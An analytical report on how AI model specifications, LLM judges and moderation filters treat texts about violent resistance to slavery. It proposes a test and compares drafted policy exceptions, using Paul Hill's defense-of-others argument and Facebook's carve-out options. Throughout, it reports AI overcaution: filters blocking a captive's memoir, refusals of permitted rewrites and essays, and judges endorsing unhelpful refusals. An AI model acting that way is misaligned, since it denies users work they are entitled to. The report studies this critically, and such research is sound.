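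When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic's models followed their developer's document 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. These figures do not predict how often a chatbot breaks its rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a range of good and bad answers. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well out of date.

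OpenAI's specification required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its intent. A judge of that kind might also fail a chatbot for giving the woman in forced labor specific advice on getting out safely.

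Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that a specification does not settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and teaching a moral lesson, and gave them to twelve models. The models' answers differed substantially on over 70,000 of them. Where the five OpenAI models differed most from one another, all five broke OpenAI's specification on 9.7% of requests, compared with 0.7% where they differed least.

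The researchers also had three models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked the cases and found that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness.

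Gemini and Claude disagreed about a case similar to the teacher's request for a simpler version of Garnet's address. A user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini accepted the refusal because a conscientious employee may push back on a request that goes against the user's interests. Claude called it a violation because OpenAI's specification lets models transform text that users supply. A teacher who supplies a violent abolitionist text could also be refused, despite the written rule on transformation.

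In another example, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found all of these answers compliant, so a model can follow its specification and still give no help to a person in danger.

The OpenAI models also refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The student's one-sided essay defending a fugitive could meet a similar refusal. But the comparison is loose, because only the vaccine essay would have to contradict the medical evidence.

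### Tests on historical and violent texts

Nobody appears to have published a test of how chatbots or classifiers handle violent resistance by enslaved people. The most closely related evidence comes from studies of captivity, race and historical documents.

Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman whom the Austrians captured in war and held for 11 years. After two attempts, Gemini's safety filter had blocked 174 of 755 sentences (23%). It also blocked 19% of the sentences in a German version, so the memoir's content probably mattered more than its language.

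The filter flagged one sentence in all four of its harm categories, including sexually explicit content. In that sentence, Osman Agha's captor beats him and has a blacksmith shackle him. Sentences flagged for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near his capture and escape. Much of the resistance in a slave narrative would probably appear in similar passages. The study covers one memoir and a model that Google has since replaced, but it shows that a filter can block a captive's own account when the user wants only a translation.

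A filter could flag slave narratives for slurs as well as violence, because they often quote enslavers. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, had two small Llama models list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They found that the models' safeguards caused "substantial narrative erasure". *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) audited five moderation services, one of them based on Llama Guard, and found that they were more likely to suppress speech about most identity groups than other speech.

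Historians have reported similar problems. *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’* (Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, 2025) reports that an AI system flagged the word "genocide" on a conference poster and proposed "G Studies" instead, and that Gemini stopped partway through digitizing a Nazi document. These anecdotes do not show how often such problems occur.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A model that does this might refuse to help a fugitive from slavery avoid the marshals, even though avoiding them involves no violence. However, the finding does not show how models judge violent resistance, because evading a rule differs from fighting the person who enforces it.

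Models also seem not to simply refuse this kind of content. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models asked about challenged books mostly changed how much they warned and hedged, and that the framing of the question had a large effect. Scalawag's *The AI Myth of Solomon Fairfax* (2026) criticizes a channel that turns true stories of Black resistance into AI-made tales of slave revenge, which many viewers take as fact. The safeguards on the channel's AI tools, whichever they were, did not prevent this.

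*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for civil rights collections at the University of South Carolina. One version assigns risk levels to terms from civil rights history. If a question seems risky, or the language model's answer seems uncertain, the chatbot uses expert-approved answers instead of answering freely or refusing. This protects accuracy, but it works only for questions the experts have anticipated. The risk levels depend on keywords, so a question about why people armed themselves could be rated as risky as a request to organize an attack.

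### A proposed test

A proposed experiment, which nobody has run, would keep the violent act the same and change the circumstances one at a time. In every version, a captive woman strikes a man with an iron bar and kills him.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| The man's legal status | A kidnapper with no legal claim in 1851; an enslaver in 1851; a deputy marshal with a federal warrant in 1851; the boss of a forced-labor site today |
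| Timing | While he is tying her up; while he sleeps and she is locked in; a week after her escape |
| People resisting | She acts alone; one rescuer helps; a dozen neighbors come at an alarm they had arranged |
| Request | Report the killing; judge it; argue that it was right; imitate an old call to arms; urge living people to do the same |

Combining these versions gives 180 prompts. A classifier that takes a written policy as input would judge each prompt under the four texts compared earlier, from Meta, MLCommons, Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 720 judgments. It would then judge the prompts again with a self-defense exception added to each text. Chatbots would answer the same prompts under their own developers' rules, and the classifier would also judge those answers, since a filter may allow a request but block the reply.

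The changes in the results would show how a model applies the rule. Under MLCommons' ban on endorsing "unlawful" violence, a model that applied the law of 1851 might accept an essay defending the woman's violence against the kidnapper but reject one defending her violence against the enslaver. A model that applied present law would treat the two essays alike. Under Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence", the man's legal status should make no difference, so different results for the two essays would suggest the model was adding a legal test that the rule doesn't contain.

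If a model accepted the essay when the woman acted alone but rejected it when neighbors helped, it might be treating organization as a sign of extremism. The killing a week after her escape and the new calls to violence would serve as checks, because a model that approved of those along with everything else would be generally permissive rather than applying an exception.

People would have to decide the right answers first. Lawyers and historians could label every prompt under every policy, and they could answer that the text does not settle the matter. The model judges in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed only moderately with each other, which is a good reason not to leave the scoring to models. Where the experts disagreed, the policy's writers would learn which words were unclear.

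The scoring should separate full answers, answers with heavy warnings, refusals that offer other help and bare refusals. Counting refusals alone would miss the warnings and hedging that the study of restricted books found. It would also make no distinction between a refusal that directed a captive to an anti-trafficking group and one that told her nothing.

Each prompt would need many runs because a single run could give the wrong impression. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a prompt about anti-abortion movements that GPT-4.1 had not refused before but refused in 75 of 100 further runs. Twenty runs of each prompt would produce 3,600 answers per chatbot, and the testers could run any prompt that gave mixed results 100 times.

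Every prompt should also state whether a court would free the woman, because whether violence was necessary depends on it and models might otherwise make different assumptions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) includes this kind of detail in a scenario where a traffic officer demands a bribe, stating that contesting the charge is costly and rarely works. A smaller set of prompts could vary only the sentence about the court, to test whether the answers change.

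The characters in the test should have invented names so that models can't repeat what they have learned about Celia or William Parker, but a model might respond differently to those famous cases. The results would not show what a company's human reviewers do with flagged conversations. They would also go out of date quickly, so the testers would have to repeat the test after each major change to a policy or model.

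## Ways to write the exception, and what each would let through

A company that ran such a test and disliked the results would have to rewrite its rule. If the rule bans promoting violence, and treats arguing that past violence was right as promoting it, a student's defense of William Parker's armed resistance at Christiana would need an exception. The table gives four ways to write one. The wording is illustrative and isn't taken from any company's policy.

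| Draft | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Immediate threat | "Text may defend force used to stop an attack on oneself or someone else, if the attack was under way or about to begin and the force was no more than necessary." |
| History | "Text may defend violence in past events if it does not urge or threaten violence against living people." |
| Human rights | "Violence is unlawful if it violates human rights, whatever local law says. Slavery and forced labor are always unlawful. Text may defend necessary and proportionate force against unlawful violence." |
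| Captivity | "Text may defend necessary and proportionate force, by individuals or groups, to free a person held by force as property or for labor, or to prevent such captivity. It may not defend force against anyone who is not helping to hold or seize that person." |

All four would keep the bans on violent tactics and planning. The difficulty is allowing a defense of Parker without also allowing a defense of everyone else who kills and says he was protecting others.

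### Paul Hill's claim to defend others

On July 29, 1994, Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, waited about an hour outside an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *Hill v. State* (1996), he then shot and killed the clinic's doctor, John Britton, and James Barrett, a volunteer who had driven Britton there, and wounded Barrett's wife, June.

Hill had worked out his justification the year before, after Michael Griffin killed another Pensacola abortion doctor, David Gunn. In a "defensive action statement", Hill declared that any force that is legitimate to protect a born child is also legitimate to protect an unborn one. Olson (2011) counts 28 other signers in *The Politics of Protestant Violence*, while the Southern Poverty Law Center counts 33 in *The Signers*.

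Hill's trial brief, published as *In Defense of Another* (1995) and adapted from an article by the law student Michael Hirsh, goes through the requirements of self-defense law one by one. It argues that the harm was imminent because Britton was moments from starting work, that lesser force had not worked because pickets and blockades had mostly only delayed abortions, and that the fetuses could not retreat. It also notes that Florida's statute allowed deadly force to protect "another", not "another person".

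The brief also compares Hill to the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape slavery. It recounts that in 1860 Harriet Tubman pulled two marshals away from Charles Nalle, a captured fugitive in Troy, New York, and helped get him to a boat. The brief argues that if Hill deserves punishment, so did people like Tubman.

The trial judge did not let Hill present this defense. The jury convicted him after twenty minutes, and Florida executed him in 2003. The Florida justices had upheld the judge's ruling. They reasoned that abortion was legal and so could not be a "harm" that justified force, so they did not have to decide whether a fetus was "another".

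The court's reasoning excludes Hill, but in 1860 it would also have excluded Nalle's rescuers, because returning him to slavery was legal. A policy writer who wants to treat the two cases differently must find another distinction or apply present law to both.

### Testing the drafts on paired cases

Parker and Hill each used deadly force on behalf of others, moments before something the law allowed, and each thought the law was unjust. Hill told his jury that the government was "unjust as it does not protect human life", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspect in Abortion Slayings Acts as Own Attorney at Trial*.

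The other pair involves violence on behalf of a whole group. The captives on the *Creole* rebelled to escape slavery. Some white supremacists claim that immigration is exterminating the white race and that attacks on immigrants are therefore self-defense. The table shows how each draft would treat a text arguing that the violence was right. It also includes a present-day captive because some drafts protect only people in the past.

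| Violence the text defends | Immediate threat | History | Human rights | Captivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker's group resists Gorsuch's party | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hill shoots Britton | Unclear | Depends on what counts as past | Probably not allowed | Not allowed |
| The *Creole* captives rebel | Probably not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A gunman attacks immigrants to "save" his race | Not allowed | Not allowed if recent | Not allowed | Not allowed |
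| A captive today kills her sleeping captor | Probably not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if necessary | Allowed if necessary |

The immediate-threat draft handles Hill surprisingly badly because he acted closer to the harm he feared than the *Creole* captives did. A reviewer could reject his claim on other grounds. Barrett performed no abortions, and the brief abandons the necessity requirement by arguing that lethal force was reasonable "even if a lesser amount of force might have been sufficient". But a reviewer who considered abortion an attack on "someone else" might accept the defense from a killer who attacked only an abortion provider and argued that lesser force would have failed. The draft could define who counts as "someone else", but that would require the moral judgment that the narrow wording was meant to avoid.

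This draft works better against the gunman. The people he shoots are not attacking anyone, so a reviewer can reject his claim without debating immigration. But the draft probably also excludes the *Creole* revolt and violence against a sleeping captor, unless the company adds that confinement counts as an attack.

The history draft is the easiest to apply, since a reviewer can usually look up when something happened. But it doesn't test whether the violence was defensive. It would allow an essay arguing that Mann was right to shoot Lydia, one defending the mobs that killed Black people after Nat Turner's revolt, and one arguing that Turner's men were right to kill an infant. Some companies might accept this because their reviewers wouldn't have to take sides.

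They would still have to choose a cutoff. If it were 25 years after a person's death, as in AILuminate's rule on defamation, a chatbot could now defend the killing of Britton, who died in 1994. Other doctors still perform abortions and could become targets. A cutoff of a century would exclude Hill, but no cutoff would help a person in forced labor today.

The human rights draft has better legal support. The charter for the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders listed enslavement as a crime against humanity "whether or not in violation of domestic law". The standard also would not be new to Meta. The Oversight Board notes that the company committed in 2021 to respecting human rights under a set of UN principles.

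However, Hill's brief quotes the same passage of the charter, which also lists murder and extermination. It also relies on a Nuremberg case about a Nazi agency that pressured or forced Polish and other Eastern European workers to have abortions. The comparison is weak because women going to the Pensacola clinic were not forced laborers under the control of the Gestapo. But a model would have to recognize this difference, and a general instruction to apply "human rights" would not help it much, so the draft is safest where it names slavery and forced labor.

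The race-extermination claim is a problem for this draft because extermination is a human rights violation. People who face it may have to fight before any court or UN body has confirmed what is happening, so requiring an official finding would exclude some of them. A better test would be what the people being attacked were doing. That would cover someone who fights armed men carrying out a massacre, but not a gunman who shoots immigrants in a shop.

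The captivity draft separates both pairs by whether the people attacked were holding or seizing someone as property or for labor, which a reviewer can often check. Gorsuch was doing that and Britton was not. Court records and memoirs usually settle the question for famous historical cases, but when a stranger describes her own situation, a chatbot has only her word.

Hill's supporters could object that this draft assumes its conclusion. His brief describes both enslaved people and fetuses as "persons for some purposes; non-persons for others", and says courts wrongly denied protection to both. The draft does take a moral position, since it names one wrong and omits the one Hill claimed to be preventing. But it would not penalize opposition to abortion, because a user could still ask for an essay arguing that abortion is wrong, or for an account of Hill's reasoning. Opposing abortion also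 did not mean supporting the killings. Christianity Today's *Florida Shootings Stifle Pro-lifers* (1994) reports that most pro-life groups quickly denounced them. Florida's Catholic bishops also condemned them, in a brief that supported Hill on a point about his sentence.

John Brown's case is a useful check on the captivity draft because he opposed slavery. In Kansas in 1856, he and his men hacked five proslavery settlers to death. Olson writes that proslavery settlers had threatened to annihilate Brown's family, and that Brown regarded the killings as self-defense. In Olson's view, Brown and Hill each identified so completely with the people they wanted to protect that any violence on their behalf seemed defensive to them, even if the defender struck first. Under the captivity draft, a writer could not rely on that reasoning and would have to show that the five settlers were helping to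 hold or seize someone. Their support for slavery would not be enough.

Read literally, the draft also covers prisoners, because they are held by force and many of them work. It would let a chatbot defend an attack on guards during an ordinary prison escape. Excluding "lawful imprisonment" would fix this but bring back the lawfulness test, and a government could then protect a forced-labor camp by calling it a prison. A better exclusion would cover people imprisoned after a fair trial who can still challenge their detention in court. Hearings under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 would not count as fair trials, because the accused could not testify.

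### Facebook's four options

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar choice about threats against criminals. In 2020 its rules generally banned threats but let users call for violence against people whom news reports or similar sources had described as violent criminals or sex offenders. The exception also covered organizations and individuals that Facebook had listed as dangerous. A user could write "Let's kill them" or "He should be stabbed", but not "I am going to kill Joe".

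Facebook's *Violence & Incitement Carve-outs* (2020), a slide deck for an internal policy meeting that November, compares four options.

| Option | Costs that Facebook listed |
|---|---|
| Keep the exception and clarify its terms | Could encourage vigilantism; harms marginalized groups, who are more often accused of violence; hard to automate |
| Stop allowing calls for action, but allow wishes, advocacy and conditional threats against perpetrators of severe violence or sexual offenses | Limits some speech about justice; hard to explain to users; may cause inconsistent enforcement |
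| Limit the exception to listed organizations and individuals, and groups of violent criminals | Removes speech about individual criminals, including calls for justice |
| End the exception for violent criminals | Limits speech about current events; treats listed groups differently from other violent people |

The slides recommend prohibiting calls for action but allowing milder statements. Users could still write that a suspect accused of killing two police officers "deserves a bullet to the head", but not "Let's inject her with botox until she dies" about a mother who poisoned her son. This rule depends on the form of the sentence, which is easier to check than guilt, though both sentences express a wish for someone's death.

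Facebook consulted 47 outside people and organizations. Many feared vigilante violence, while safety groups said that a ban would further silence victims. According to the slides, research had not found evidence that incitement on social media causes offline violence, partly because such research is hard to do. The slides include no error rates or counts of affected posts, so the listed drawbacks are staff judgments.

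The recommended option would have favored Gorsuch's side at Christiana. A user could have posted that Parker deserved a bullet, because he was a suspect in a killing, but the same post about Gorsuch, who had followed federal law, would have been removed. An exception that depends on who has been accused of a crime follows the law of the time, even if it never mentions lawfulness. Facebook's staff noticed a version of this problem when they listed the harm to marginalized groups.

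By the time of the Oversight Board's Sudan case, Meta had apparently moved closer to the option that limited the exception to listed targets, but still allowed the calls for action that its staff had wanted to drop.

### Narrow or wide wording

People who favor narrow wording can point to Hill's history. He needed no tactical help. He bought a shotgun two days before the killings and practiced with it. Before he killed Britton in the summer of 1994, he had spent a year spreading an argument for such killings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Suspect Has Advocated Clinic Violence*, he told church groups around the country that killing abortion providers was justifiable, and said that spring that he did not believe God wanted him to shoot doctors himself.

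Hirsh had argued that allowing Griffin to claim defense of others would not inspire imitators. "There will be no flood of participants", he wrote. The law review issue containing his article came back from the printer the week after Hill's attack, and the editors reprinted the issue without the article. The episode shows how poorly a sincere writer can predict what other people will do, though it does not show that Hirsh's article influenced Hill, who had published his own argument a year earlier.

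A chatbot would make such mistakes on a larger scale than a moderator, who affects only the posts he reviews. A model that misapplies the exception could write a new defense of killing for every user who claims to be protecting someone. Private judgment is also unreliable. In *Hill v. State*, the court quoted a warning from a Pennsylvania ruling that "utter chaos" would follow if courts excused everyone who broke the law out of personal conviction.

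Supporters of wider wording can reply that courts have enforced great wrongs too. Enslaved people had no vote on the Fugitive Slave Act, and a rule that follows the law in force favors whoever wrote that law. In 1850, Brown helped Black residents of Springfield, Massachusetts, form the League of Gileadites. Olson writes that Brown told his wife some were too frightened of slave catchers to sleep. Members promised to defend anyone slave catchers tried to seize. Under the immediate-threat draft, a student could defend a rescue by the League but might not be able to defend the promise, because members made it before any slave catcher came.

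Hill also complained of unjust laws at his trial, so an exception for "unjust laws" or "just causes" would cover him too. The captivity draft avoids this by naming a single wrong and limiting the targets. Other groups will then ask for exceptions, and some will deserve them, but a company can consider each request in public, whereas a general exception would leave every such decision to the model.

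A narrow exception also depends on claims a chatbot can't check. It can't see whether someone is breaking down a user's door or whether she is captive. Supporters of narrow wording can reply that a false story about a break-in usually involves one attacker on one night, while a false story about a cause can justify a whole campaign of violence. This is a serious concern for threats and plans, but a much weaker objection to an essay on Christiana, because the reader can check the facts and the people involved are dead.

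These differences favor using two rules. The captivity draft suits arguments about whether resistance was right. For threats against living people, a rule closer to the immediate-threat draft is better, since a mistake could get someone killed. The two rules together would still fail some captives, who might need to threaten a captor before he attacks. A company could fail fewer of them by stating that confinement counts as an attack in progress.

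### OpenAI's reasons for following rules

Instead of writing an exception, a company could trust its model to recognize that Parker was right and Hill was wrong. OpenAI rejects that approach in its account of the Model Spec. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

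OpenAI also gives practical reasons for writing specific rules. A model has only the current conversation to work from, and rarely has information about who the user is or what will happen to the text. Specific rules make its answers to similar requests more consistent. They also give people outside the company something definite to object to, which an instruction to "be helpful and safe" would not. OpenAI adds that greater intelligence would not remove the need for rules, because intelligence does not determine how a model should weigh competing values.

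One objection to training a model to follow rules is that the rules may be wrong. In 1851, such a model under a policy that followed federal law would have refused to defend Parker. But a model acting on its company's moral views might have done no better, since many respectable people at the time thought Gorsuch was in the right. Companies can also err when they take a side, as Meta did with its exception for Ukrainians, which it had to narrow within days.

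OpenAI's reasons are much stronger against letting a model invent an exception than against writing one down. The company already takes a moral position in its Spec, which calls for a clear answer on whether slavery should be legal. A written exception allowing people to defend resistance to slavery would extend that position to a related question, and critics could read and dispute its wording.

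The wording would still need examples, since OpenAI's guide to writing classifier policies recommends a few from each side of the boundary. Parker's resistance and the *Creole* revolt could illustrate what the exception permits, and Hill's shooting, Brown's killings in Kansas and the murder of the infant in Turner's revolt could illustrate what it excludes.
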